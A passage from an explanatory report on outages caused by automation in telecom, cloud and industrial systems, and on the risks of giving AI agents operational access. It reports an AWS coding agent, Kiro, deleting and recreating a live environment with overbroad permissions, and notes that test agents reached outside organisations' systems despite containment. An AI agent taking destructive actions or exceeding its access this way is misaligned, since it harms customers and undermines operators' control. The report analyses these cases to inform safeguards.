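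Many Rogers customers could not reach 911 either, although other companies' mobile networks were working. A phone that finds no signal from its own network can make an emergency call over any other network in range. But Rogers' base stations were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to them and tried to place the call through Rogers' failed core network. More callers would have got through if the base stations had failed completely. Callers could get around the problem by removing the SIM card, but few people would think of that in an emergency.

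Australia had the same problem on 8 November 2023, when the operator Optus lost its national network for much of a day. A burst of routing changes reached about 90 of its routers. Unlike Rogers' core routers, these had a limit on routing changes, and they disconnected themselves to avoid an overload when the burst exceeded it. Together, these disconnections took down the network, much as protective relays can black out a region even when each one works correctly. Australia's communications regulator later found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach Triple Zero, the emergency number. A review for the Australian government by Richard Bean (2024) recommended that base stations stop transmitting when they lose their connection to the core network, so that phones can look for another network.

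### Optus in 2025: only the emergency calls failed

That remedy would not have helped on 18 September 2025, because the Optus core was working. Shortly after midnight, Optus and its contractor Nokia began upgrading a firewall, which filters network traffic. For more than 13 hours, most calls to Triple Zero failed in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales, although ordinary calls still went through.

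Kerry Schott, who reviewed the outage for Optus's board, counted 455 failed emergency calls. She found that staff had followed the wrong instructions. They should have diverted traffic before starting, as they had in earlier upgrades. Because they did not, emergency calls kept going to equipment that could no longer pass them on, while ordinary calls had other paths. Many phones did not try another network because they still had a good Optus signal.

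Optus had looked for problems after the upgrade. It said that ordinary calls had connected normally and that call volumes across the country had raised no alarm. Both observations were true but irrelevant to the failed emergency calls. If a national network handles five million calls in the same period and 0.5 percent of them usually fail for ordinary reasons, another 455 failures raise the rate from 0.50 to 0.51 percent, which nobody would notice.

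A count of completed emergency calls in each region would have been much more sensitive. If a region averages ten an hour and they arrive independently, the chance of an hour with none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. An alarm triggered by one silent hour would give a false warning roughly once in two and a half years. In a thinly populated region that averages two calls an hour, a silent hour occurs by chance about one time in seven, so the alarm would be useless there, and the operator would have to place test calls along the emergency route, by arrangement with the people who answer them.

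At least five customers told Optus's call centre that Triple Zero was not working, but the call centre did not pass the warnings to anyone who could act on them. Optus understood the problem only in the early afternoon, after another customer contacted it. It then quickly reversed the change, which it had been able to do all along. Setting the change to undo itself unless engineers confirmed it would not have helped, because they saw normal results and would have confirmed it.

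Authorities at first linked four deaths to the outage. South Australian police later said it was unlikely to have contributed to one of them, the death of a baby whose grandmother had quickly reached Triple Zero on another phone. Later reports link two or three deaths to the failed calls. It is hard to establish whether a faster ambulance would have saved any of these people, and failed calls can also cause harm short of death.

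An AI system that checked its work against Optus's indicators would also have reported a successful upgrade, because those indicators did not show that emergency calls were failing. More computing power or a better model would not have changed that. Someone has to decide in advance which rare services a network must never lose and measure each one separately.

### What 68 successful installations prove

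At the Senate hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had disrupted the whole FAA network when 68 earlier ones had caused no incident, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

If each installation has the same independent chance p of causing a serious failure, the chance of 68 clean installations in a row is (1 − p)^68, which falls below 5 percent only when p is above about 4.3 percent. The record was therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 23. L3Harris planned to convert 3,648 routers, according to the senators' letter in AVweb's *Senators Urge FAA to Pause Router Installations Following Ground Stop*. At a rate of 4.3 percent, those conversions would cause about 157 serious failures.

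Even this calculation is generous, because the installations were not independent. The equipment in Amarillo had been in place for about three weeks when the work in El Dorado apparently triggered it. Each new device changed the network the others were connected to, and testing one device could not show how it would behave alongside a second device and a faulty line. L3Harris has said it completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disruption. That is more relevant to its technicians' skill than to this device, of which only 69 were in operation.

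Rogers had built the same mistake into its risk-scoring software. The company first rated its seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but the algorithm lowered the rating as the earlier phases succeeded, and by the sixth phase it classed the removal of the filter as low risk. Rogers therefore gave the change less scrutiny than such changes normally receive. Xona Partners noted that industry practice calls for laboratory tests first. The earlier phases involved different commands, so their success was almost no evidence that removing the filter was safe.

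An AI agent that approves changes based on its own record of success would repeat the error faster, because it could add hundreds of harmless changes to that record in a day. The risk score should depend mainly on what a command could affect if it went wrong. Removing a filter that protects the network core would then count as high risk however well the previous week's changes had gone, and the operator would try it on a small part of the network first.

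## Automated changes and an AI coding agent at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power, storage and databases to other companies, and its software continually adjusts these systems without human approval. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, two copies of one of these programs interfered with each other and erased the address of a database service in Northern Virginia. The main disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day. AWS attributed it to conventional automation that did not involve AI. Two months later, an AI agent was involved in a much smaller AWS interruption, and Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the agent was to blame.

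The October outage affected 141 AWS services and more than 3,500 companies in 60 countries, according to *Your cloud vendors are shipping AI-generated code. More outages are coming*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company APIContext. Heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

### How the address disappeared

Programs find one another on the internet by name, and the domain name system (DNS) converts each name into numeric addresses. If the record for a name is empty, programs can't reach the service by that name, even if all of the service's machines are working.

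The name that failed belonged to DynamoDB, a database in which customers and other AWS services keep information. Requests to DynamoDB go through a large and changing set of load balancers, which share out work among servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two kinds of program keep the DNS records up to date. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactors copy the plans into DNS. Three Enactors work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails.

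An Enactor checked only once, before it started, whether its plan was newer than the one in force. That night one Enactor had to retry several records and fell far behind. The plan numbers in the table are invented, but the order of events is real.

| Step | First Enactor | Second Enactor | DynamoDB's main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 100 is new and starts work | Waits | Plan 99 |
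| 2 | Falls behind | Applies plan 140 to every record | Plan 140 |
| 3 | Writes plan 100 over plan 140 | Starts deleting old plans | Plan 100 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 100 because of its age | Empty |

Deleting the plan removed all its addresses from the record and left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply a later plan. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

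Either of two further checks would have prevented this. The first Enactor could have compared the plans again at the moment of writing, and so would not have replaced plan 140. The clean-up could have skipped any plan still in use, leaving DynamoDB to run for a while on an outdated list of addresses. AWS already had a safeguard for simultaneous updates, but it ensured only that each record received a consistent plan, which could still be an old one.

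This conflict could not have happened with a single Enactor, but a failure of that Enactor would have stopped all updates. AI agents that work on the same network could conflict in the same way. An agent may spend several minutes reading logs before it acts, and by then another agent may have changed the settings it read. Each agent has to check the settings immediately before it acts, and the equipment has to reject commands based on outdated settings.

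Ordinary testing easily misses such faults because they occur only with unusual timing. But if an automated process runs 100,000 times a day, a fault with a one-in-a-million chance will appear about every ten days. In December 2026, *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) announced an AWS tool for finding such rare bugs. An AI agent writes a formal description of what a program should do, checks the code against it and writes tests to demonstrate any bug it suspects. AWS says it has used the method to fix bugs in DynamoDB and found nearly 800 reproducible bugs in 22 open-source databases and storage systems (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*). These figures are the company's own, and they do not show whether the tool would have caught the October fault.

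### Why the outage continued after the repair

Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes. They had to repair some of their internal tools before they could go further, and they restored the record at 2:25 a.m. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., but several other services had problems until the early afternoon, and some data-analysis systems took more than a day to recover.

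| Service | What went wrong | Problems lasted until |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB (database) | Empty DNS record | 2:40 a.m. |
| EC2 (virtual servers) | Expired leases, then a backlog of network settings | 1:50 p.m. |
| Network Load Balancer | Health checks failed on working machines | 2:09 p.m. |
| Lambda (runs customers' code on demand) | Lost DynamoDB, then some of its own servers | 2:15 p.m. |
| Redshift (data analysis) | Some systems waited for replacement servers | 4:05 a.m. on 21 October |

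EC2's management program holds a lease on each physical server and relies on DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. During the outage, many leases expired. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

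Suppose the program can set up 1,000 leases a minute, a request expires after five minutes, and 50,000 servers need a lease at once. The first 5,000 requests succeed. The other 45,000 expire in the queue, but the program still spends time on them, and by the time it reaches the retries, those have expired too. If engineers clear the queue and admit 4,000 requests at a time, every request succeeds and all the servers have leases after 50 minutes. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this failure and tried several other remedies before doing something similar. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the program, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

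The next program in the chain then fell behind in sending network settings to new virtual servers, so some servers started without a working connection. Automatic health checks tested these servers too early and reported failures, although the equipment was sound. The load balancers removed the servers, put them back when the next check succeeded, and removed them again. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delay triggered an automatic switch that took more capacity out of service, much as relays can disconnect healthy lines in a blackout. Engineers ended the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic switch.

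Some side effects were harder to foresee. Redshift customers in every AWS region lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half, because the software looked up user groups in Northern Virginia. The customer support site switched to another region as planned, but it still blocked legitimate users because the account database was returning incorrect data, and the site's designers had prepared for it failing to respond.

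AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during such a switch, and to test the lease recovery process that had failed. The outage led to a debate about whether customers should spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud, according to InfoQ (2025). Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, though updates to and from Virginia arrived late. These copies would have been less useful to anyone whose software still depended on Virginia, as Redshift's did.

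### Kiro and the deleted environment

Kiro, an AI coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025, can write software and make changes to live systems. On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had been involved in an AWS interruption in December 2025. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and connections in which a service runs. One senior employee said engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, but the published accounts do not identify the issue or include the agent's instructions.

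Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* reports that the interruption lasted about 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer in one region of mainland China. Cost Explorer shows AWS customers what they are spending. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave someone more access than intended, and said the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. The company said the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and had not touched computing, storage or databases. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and it called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Amazon told the Financial Times, in a statement quoted in *Tech giant blames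 ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

Much of Amazon's rebuttal is persuasive. Cost Explorer is a reporting tool, and few customers would notice its absence for half a day. An engineer with the same excessive access could have deleted the same environment with one wrong command. However, Amazon has a commercial reason to blame the settings because it sells Kiro, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change or that it deleted the environment. It calls the interruption "brief" but gives no duration.

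Despite the dispute, both accounts describe an interruption to one customer service in December and say the access rights were too broad. The newspaper's sources said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required. Amazon said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. TechTarget also treats the incident as a failure of peer review.

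The dispute hardly matters for the first step in prevention, because narrower access and a second reviewer would help whether a person or an agent makes the mistake. It matters more for how often the mistake is likely to occur. As an invented example, suppose one role in a hundred has too much access, and an engineer makes ten changes a day, of which one in 100,000 would be destructive if nothing stopped it. A thousand such engineers would have one accident about every 1,000 days. If an agent makes 500 changes a day and one in 10,000 is destructive, perhaps because deleting and rebuilding an environment is routine in the test systems from which it learned, a thousand agents would have an accident about every two days. Access settings that were good enough for people could therefore become inadequate for agents, even if Amazon is right that the settings were at fault.

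### The retail outages of March 2026

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. The worst lasted six hours and prevented customers from checking out or seeing prices and account details. More than 22,000 users reported problems on the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon blamed a software deployment.

An internal Amazon document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the phrase was removed before the meeting where staff were to discuss the document. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, attributes this to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon responded on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice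 that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems had allowed the error to spread further than it should have.

According to Amazon, the AI tool only gave advice, the lowest level of authority an AI system can have, but the advice still contributed to an outage. An engineer who opens an old wiki page may notice clues that the page is outdated, such as its date or an unfamiliar product name, but an AI tool's summary can omit them. The tool should therefore report the age and source of what it recommends.

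Amazon also denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. According to CNBC's reporting, as cited by Roytburg, Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the retail systems, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Both statements could be true if the extra checks apply to all critical changes, whether or not engineers used AI. The peer review that AWS added after December is a separate measure and does not apply only to AI.

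The main examples in TechRadar's article do not support its claim that AI-generated code is already making cloud outages more frequent and more severe. Conventional automation caused the October outage, and by the article's own account, nobody classed the Cloudflare failure of November 2025 as a case of AI-written code.

The public evidence is also uneven. AWS commits to publishing a detailed summary only when a failure has a broad and significant impact on customers. The October outage met that threshold, so outsiders can follow it almost minute by minute. The Kiro interruption was far too small, and outsiders know about it only from leaks and a rebuttal. Companies are therefore least likely to explain the small incidents that would show how AI agents go wrong.

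### How researchers test agents that run networks

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, May 2026, updated August 2026) surveys research on AI agents that operate networks and cloud services. It identifies 13 systems that researchers had tested on such work. Eight could only read data and help with diagnosis, and the other five could propose changes or make them within narrow limits.

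None of the 13 studies tested the full sequence a live change needs, in which the agent proposes a change, an independent check approves it, the system carries it out, and something reverses it if it goes wrong. The evidence was strongest for reading and diagnosis, and weaker for agents with more power to act.

The survey ranks tests on a five-step ladder of realism.

| Type of test | What success shows | What it leaves open |
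|---|---|---|
| Written questions about logs, faults and settings | The model knows the subject | Whether it can gather evidence or avoid a harmful action |
| Replay of recorded tool use | The agent asks useful questions in a sensible order | What its actions would do to a system |
| Sandbox, such as a simulator or digital twin | Its changes work in the model | Anything the model omits |
| Live test network with deliberate faults | It copes with changing and incomplete data | Whether it is safe at full scale with real customers |
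| Small live trial with automatic reversal | A bad change can be caught and undone within set limits | Rare faults and effects outside the trial area |

The third column goes somewhat beyond the survey, which mostly describes what each type of test can measure. The October outage shows why even the top level of testing is not enough. The DNS automation had run successfully on live systems, and it would probably have passed a small trial too, because the conflict arose only when an Enactor was unusually slow. Researchers could have deliberately caused that delay on a live test network. To expose the later failures, they would also have needed to keep the database offline until the leases expired, and then watch the recovery.

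Bilal and colleagues also use an invented example to show how an average can hide how well a safeguard works. An agent carries out 40 trial changes, half of them harmful, and automatic reversal undoes 18 of the 20 harmful changes and 2 of the 20 good ones. The overall reversal rate is 50 percent, but the safeguard catches 90 percent of harmful changes and wrongly reverses 10 percent of good ones. With only 20 harmful changes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 68 to 99 percent, so an operator could not rule out that the safeguard misses nearly a third of harmful changes.

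The survey cites early results from ITBench, a set of 94 tasks in running and securing computer systems. Agents completed 13.8 percent of the reliability tasks, but models have improved greatly since then, so this score is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Even a much higher score would not show whether a safeguard can reverse an agent's mistakes. The survey also found no study focused on how people supervise such agents over a long period, so it is hard to judge how well a human reviewer would catch an agent's mistakes after months of approving good changes.

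The survey did not use two independent reviewers to select and classify each study. Companies may also use agents that they have never described in public, and one of those could have passed a complete test.

Mistakes in cloud services are also unusually easy to recover from. In October the database's contents survived, customers' running servers kept working, and engineers could restore the missing record by writing it again. The environment that Kiro deleted consisted of software and settings, which engineers can rebuild from stored copies. A burnt-out transformer has to be physically replaced, and a large one can take more than a year to arrive. Reversing the command that started a blackout does not bring the grid back. Small live trials are also harder on a grid, because the effects of a change can spread far outside the trial area. AWS could switch off its DNS automation worldwide while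 it looked for the fault, but a grid operator cannot switch off its protective relays while it investigates.

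## Plants and wind turbines disturbed through their data networks

Much of the equipment in power stations, refineries and factories cannot handle the sudden bursts of traffic that cloud servers are designed to handle, and routine network activity has made some of it stop or move. This equipment is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or drive physical machinery. People and conventional software caused the accidents described here, and two other cases were deliberate attacks. Investigators have not linked any of these cases to AI.

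### Why plant networks are fragile

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as a pump or a valve. It reads its sensors, runs its program, sets its outputs and starts again, often dozens of times a second. If one cycle takes too long, an internal timer typically stops the controller, because a late command can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

These devices often stay in service for 15 years or more, and owners may be able to update them only when the plant is down for maintenance. The designers of older models expected a few known machines to send a few known kinds of message, so they had little reason to test how a device would respond to an unfamiliar message or to ten thousand familiar ones.

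Plants also have to treat missing data differently from websites, which can show an old figure for a while. If a safety system loses the reading of a boiler's water level, the water may be gone, so designers usually make the system shut the boiler down. This protects people, but a data fault can then stop a plant in which nothing else is wrong.

Engineers commonly divide an industrial network into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0, through controllers and control rooms, to business computers at levels 4 and 5. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use this scheme in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology. They report that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at the business levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Whether it is safe to keep a language model at the business levels depends on what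 else can pass between the levels.

### Browns Ferry: two pumps on one network

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Unit 3 of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, and the operators shut the reactor down manually. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2007), the plant's owner concluded that excessive traffic on an internal network had made the pumps' controllers malfunction.

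The pumps drive water through the reactor core, where some of it boils. When the pumps stop, the water flows more slowly and more of it turns to steam. The extra steam weakens the nuclear reaction, but with a delay, so power and steam can start to swing up and down together. Reactors of this type are therefore generally not allowed to run at high power with low flow, and the plant's procedures required an immediate shutdown.

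Each pump had its own controller, and both stopped responding. Operators had to switch the control power off and on before they could restart the equipment. A third controller, which ran part of the water purification system and had a built-in duplicate, failed at the same moment. Having spares did not help because all the controllers were on the same network.

A device has to read every broadcast message on its network before it can discard the ones meant for others. In an invented example, a controller repeats its cycle every 20 milliseconds (ms) and needs 12 ms of each cycle for its own program, which leaves 8 ms for reading messages. If each message takes 0.05 ms to read, the controller can handle 160 a cycle, or 8,000 a second. A 10-megabit network, the kind installed at Browns Ferry, can carry nearly 15,000 of the shortest messages a second. Reading that many would take about 15 ms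 a cycle, so the controller would run out of time while the network was still within its capacity. Staff at the plant tested the real controllers and found that they failed under traffic the network could carry.

Nobody established where the traffic came from. The Register's *'Data storm' blamed for nuclear plant shutdown* (2007) named a PLC as the apparent source, but according to the NRC's notice, the device's vendor thought the PLC's failure was a likely symptom of the flood. In Control Global's *Network Design and Testing* (2007), an industry blogger suggested that a malfunctioning device or a network scan by IT staff might have caused the traffic, but said there was too little detail to judge. In July 2007 the NRC told Congress that the source was still not conclusively known. It had ruled out a cyberattack, partly because the control network had no connection to networks outside the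 plant.

That isolation did not protect against the plant's own equipment. The owner's spokesman told The Register that the network was "connected to a very large number of controllers and devices". Before restarting the reactor, staff disconnected the pump controllers from the network and did the same at Unit 2. They later installed firewalls to limit the traffic reaching each vulnerable controller.

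The reactor's safety systems worked throughout. Under US rules, a failure in other equipment must not stop them from working. However, the NRC warned that the consequences of a similar flood of network traffic elsewhere would depend on which devices shared the network.

### Hatch: an update on a business computer

The disturbance at Browns Ferry stayed on one network, but a later one at Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia apparently crossed between networks. On 7 March 2008 an engineer installed an update on a business computer that collected chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system, and the reactor shut down automatically, according to *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008). The unit was offline for 48 hours.

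The update was meant to synchronize data between the two machines. The engineer did not know this, or that restarting one machine would force the other to reset. Other staff had already discovered that data could pass in both directions between the business and control networks. A company spokeswoman said those staff had been looking for vulnerabilities but had not yet corrected this one. Engineers later removed the network connections between the affected servers.

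NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* records that the reactor lost its supply of feedwater and its water level fell, although Krebs says that the safety systems mistook missing data for a fall in the plant's cooling water. The shutdown began when the level was 3 inches above the reference mark. Two backup systems started when it was 35 inches below the mark, and it fell to about 60 inches below before they restored it. The top of the fuel was about 150 inches below the mark, so about 90 inches (2.3 metres) of water still covered it.

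The plant filed that notice on the day of the event, while it was still investigating the cause. Both accounts could be true if the reset interrupted the feedwater and caused a real drop. That would be more worrying than a false reading, because a change to a data file would have altered the physical state of a reactor.

The flow in one backup system oscillated until operators took manual control. Joe Weiss, a control system consultant quoted by Krebs, said that every automatic shutdown "unnecessarily" tests a plant's safety systems, even when they respond as designed. He put the cost of replacement power at about $1 million a day.

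The computer at Hatch was on the business network, where the government guidance places most language models. An AI agent allowed to update only business computers could have made the same change without exceeding its permissions, which would list the computers it may change but not the other machines that copy data from them. To prevent this, the plant would have to restrict the connection between the two networks, for example with hardware that lets data leave the control network but not enter it.

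Working on a live control system can be even more dangerous. In June 1999 a fuel pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington, and three young people died. The control computer had stopped responding shortly before the rupture, so operators could not relieve the pressure in time. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the company had been doing database work on the system while using it to run the pipeline. It listed this as one of several causes, along with old excavation damage to the pipe.

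### When a scan moves a robot arm

The engineer at Hatch knew that he was changing something, but SP 800-82, the guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes accidents in which people were only trying to find out what was on a network.

In one case, staff ran a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network and notes which ones answer. The network controlled robot arms about nine feet (2.7 metres) long. During the sweep, an arm that had been on standby became active and swung through 180 degrees. In another case, a sweep to inventory equipment froze a system in a chip factory and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In a third, consultants testing the security of a gas utility's office network strayed into a part connected to its SCADA system, which locked up. The utility could not send gas through its pipelines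 for four hours.

The guide does not explain why the arm moved, and it names none of the companies. The stories date from 2005 or earlier, and newer controllers generally tolerate such messages better. But some equipment from that period is still running. The owner of a network with both old and new devices may not know which ones are vulnerable, and this is often why the owner wants an inventory.

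These accidents matter for AI agents because many agents begin a task by exploring the network. An agent asked to find out why a pump is slow might reasonably list the devices on the network, query each one and try again if a device doesn't reply. This is harmless on an office network but can disrupt equipment on a plant network. Giving an agent read-only access isn't enough to make it safe, because a ping sweep can cause disruption without writing anything. A device that doesn't reply may already be overloaded, in which case querying it again makes the problem worse.

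A limit on network traffic has to reflect what the weakest device can process, because a cap on total bandwidth can still allow enough messages to make that device fail. In a fictional example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a company requires an AI system's data collection to stay below 80 percent of network bandwidth. On a 10-megabit network, that would allow nearly 12,000 of the shortest messages a second. If they were broadcasts, the controller in the earlier example would fail at 8,000 a second.

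An agent can inspect a plant's network more safely by working from a copy of the plant's data on a separate server, or by monitoring a copy of the traffic that the devices already exchange. Neither method sends anything to the controllers, but the results are incomplete, since a device that rarely communicates may not appear. If someone has to query the devices directly, they can first try the query on a spare controller of the same model, then wait for a maintenance shutdown to use it on the plant.

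Telling an AI agent to stay off the plant network is weak protection on its own, because in 2026 AI agents reached systems belonging to outside organisations during tests that their developers believed were contained. A physical barrier between the networks does not depend on the agent following instructions.

### Triton: interference that stopped a refinery twice

Many hazardous plants have separate safety controllers that detect dangerous temperatures or pressures and shut the process down if the ordinary controls fail. In 2017 intruders interfered with such controllers at a plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware that researchers named Triton. The plant shut down automatically in June and again in August.

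The US Department of Justice charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the attack, in an indictment unsealed in March 2022. The department alleged that the conspirators wanted to be able to cause physical damage while the safety system appeared to be working normally. Instead, their interference caused faults that led to the two emergency shutdowns. The charges have not gone to trial.

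The security company FireEye, whose Mandiant unit investigated the August shutdown, also judged that the intruders had stopped the plant by accident. It had only moderate confidence in this because nobody outside the group could be certain of its plans. But a shutdown exposed the intrusion, and an attacker who wanted lasting access to the safety system would have had good reason to avoid that. The safety controllers ran the same program on several processors and compared them. When a comparison failed, the controllers entered a safe state, which stopped the process.

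The first shutdown, in June, did not expose the attack. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to it, said at a conference in 2019 that staff and the equipment's maker had treated the shutdown as an ordinary malfunction and restarted the plant. Their decision was understandable, since safety controllers sometimes fail and an idle refinery loses money every hour, but it left the intruders in place for about two more months.

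A safety system that has stopped working unnoticed is more dangerous than one that shuts the plant down. If a process needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years and the safety system fails one time in a thousand, an accident should occur about once in 10,000 years. With the safety system disabled, the expected interval falls to ten years. The plant would look the same on an ordinary day, because the process rarely needs the protection.

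A well-meant change could create the same exposure. An AI agent asked to reduce false alarms might loosen a safety limit, and the resulting improvement in production figures could hide the danger until a real emergency. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they are unreliable and can make up answers. The agencies also warn that tighter coupling between actions increases the risk of cascading failure.

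### KA-SAT: 5,800 turbines out of contact

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the KA-SAT communications satellite. Viasat, the satellite's owner, said the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In May 2022 the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre believed the main target was the Ukrainian military.

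Some of the modems were at wind farms. The German manufacturer Enercon lost normal remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 turbines in Germany and elsewhere in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11,000 MW. The turbines kept generating because each has its own controller, which turns the rotor into the wind, adjusts the blades and stops the machine in a storm or after a fault without needing a satellite link.

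Wind farms are often in places without a fixed line or reliable mobile signal, and a satellite dish is a quick way to connect them. Enercon's service centre used the satellite link to monitor each turbine, diagnose faults and restart turbines that had stopped for minor reasons. Without the link, a technician might have to drive to the site.

The loss of the data link would therefore have become more serious with time, because equipment that runs well on its own for a day may still need its link within two weeks. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that each of the 5,800 turbines stops about once every 30 days for a problem that staff can normally clear remotely. About 193 turbines would stop each day at first. If technicians could visit 100 a day, roughly 800 turbines, or about 1,500 MW of capacity, would be standing still after ten days. Enercon did not report a backlog of this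 size.

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, did not expect the attack to affect grid stability, because the grid operators had other means of communication. The manufacturer monitors a turbine's health, while a grid operator may need to reduce the turbine's output when lines are full. If both had relied on the same modem, grid operators could have lost the ability to reduce wind power when a line was overloaded.

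The satellite, its main ground equipment and the physical parts of the modems were undamaged. In less than a morning, the attack had disabled the modems by overwriting data they needed to connect. Viasat said that a factory reset could restore them, but the company could not reach disconnected modems through the satellite. Rogers' engineers faced a similar obstacle in Canada that July, because they relied on the failed network to reach the faulty equipment. Viasat had sent distributors nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March. Enercon reported in April, almost two months after the attack, that more than 95 percent of the affected turbines were back online.

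The wind farms probably lost their connection as a side effect of the attack. The attackers may not have known that the turbines used the network, and a company that made a mistake with a modem update might not have known either. Even Viasat did not necessarily know what each customer had connected to its modems.

### Stopping safely and carrying on safely

Local equipment contained the harm in all four main cases, either by stopping, as the reactors and the refinery did, or by continuing to run, as the turbines did.

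| Equipment | What failed | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry reactor | Controllers of both recirculation pumps | Safety systems and manual shutdown |
| Hatch reactor | Feedwater supply | Automatic shutdown and backup water |
| Saudi refinery | Safety controllers' normal operation | Their built-in comparison, which stopped the process |
| Wind turbines | Satellite link | Each turbine's own controller |

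Stopping is usually right for a reactor or a refinery, where continuing without reliable control could injure people, but it would have been a poor choice for the turbines. Continental Europe's grid keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. If all 5,800 turbines had stopped when they lost the link, the lost output would have used up that reserve within moments, even if they had been producing at only 27 percent of their capacity. A rule that makes each machine safer can endanger the grid if thousands of machines follow it at once, as the data centres in Virginia did.

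A turbine can run without its data connection because its controller measures the wind and the state of the machine directly. But if an AI system in a distant data centre had been setting the turbine's output every few minutes, the controller would also have needed a rule for what to do when new settings stopped arriving. Holding the last setting is reasonable for a minute, but it may be wrong an hour later when the grid's needs have changed.

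Operators also helped contain the disturbances. At Browns Ferry they shut the reactor down and reset the controllers, and at Hatch they steadied a backup system by hand. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills needed when it fails. They recommend that staff practise checking AI output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or the sound and vibration of a machine. A plant that automates routine adjustments should therefore expect to pay for practice that staff used to get from ordinary work.

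### What operators do not publish

Two of the best-documented accidents happened at nuclear plants. Weiss told Krebs that such events become public because the NRC documents unusual events, whereas other plants do not disclose theirs. He expected that non-nuclear plants had had similar accidents. As a consultant in this field, he had an interest in saying so, but the difference in reporting is real, so the two accidents do not show that nuclear plants are especially fragile.

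Efforts to collect cases have also stalled. RISI, a public database of industrial incidents, was last updated in January 2015, and further updates are listed as on hold. Its entries include the crash of a food company's PLCs during an IT audit in 1995 and another PLC crash at a food plant in 2005. Both resemble the accidents in the NIST guide and suggest that the problem extends well beyond robot arms and chip factories.

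Nobody can estimate how often a scan or an update disturbs a plant, because companies rarely publish the accidents and almost nobody records the scans that cause no trouble. Two known failures could come from a hundred scans or from a million. An AI agent trained on published accounts would have the same gap in its knowledge. Its training data would include many guides to mapping an office network but very few descriptions of what happened when someone tried the same thing in a factory.

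Near misses are probably the largest group of incidents missing from public lists. If a controller freezes for a few seconds during a network scan and then recovers, the only record may be a line in a maintenance log that doesn't mention the scan. Companies that plan to give agents access to OT could start by matching their own logs of network activity against unexplained equipment faults. This would cost little, and they would learn more about their own devices than they could from any public list.

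## AI agents tested on simulated grids and control rooms

Most of the evidence on how AI agents behave on power systems comes from simulation, because an agent can repeatedly black out a simulated grid without cutting off real customers. The best-known series of tests is a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network, which the French grid operator RTE and its partners launched in 2019. Newer tests, from 2026, use language models, mostly to do an engineer's analysis rather than to operate the switches.

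### Learning to Run a Power Network

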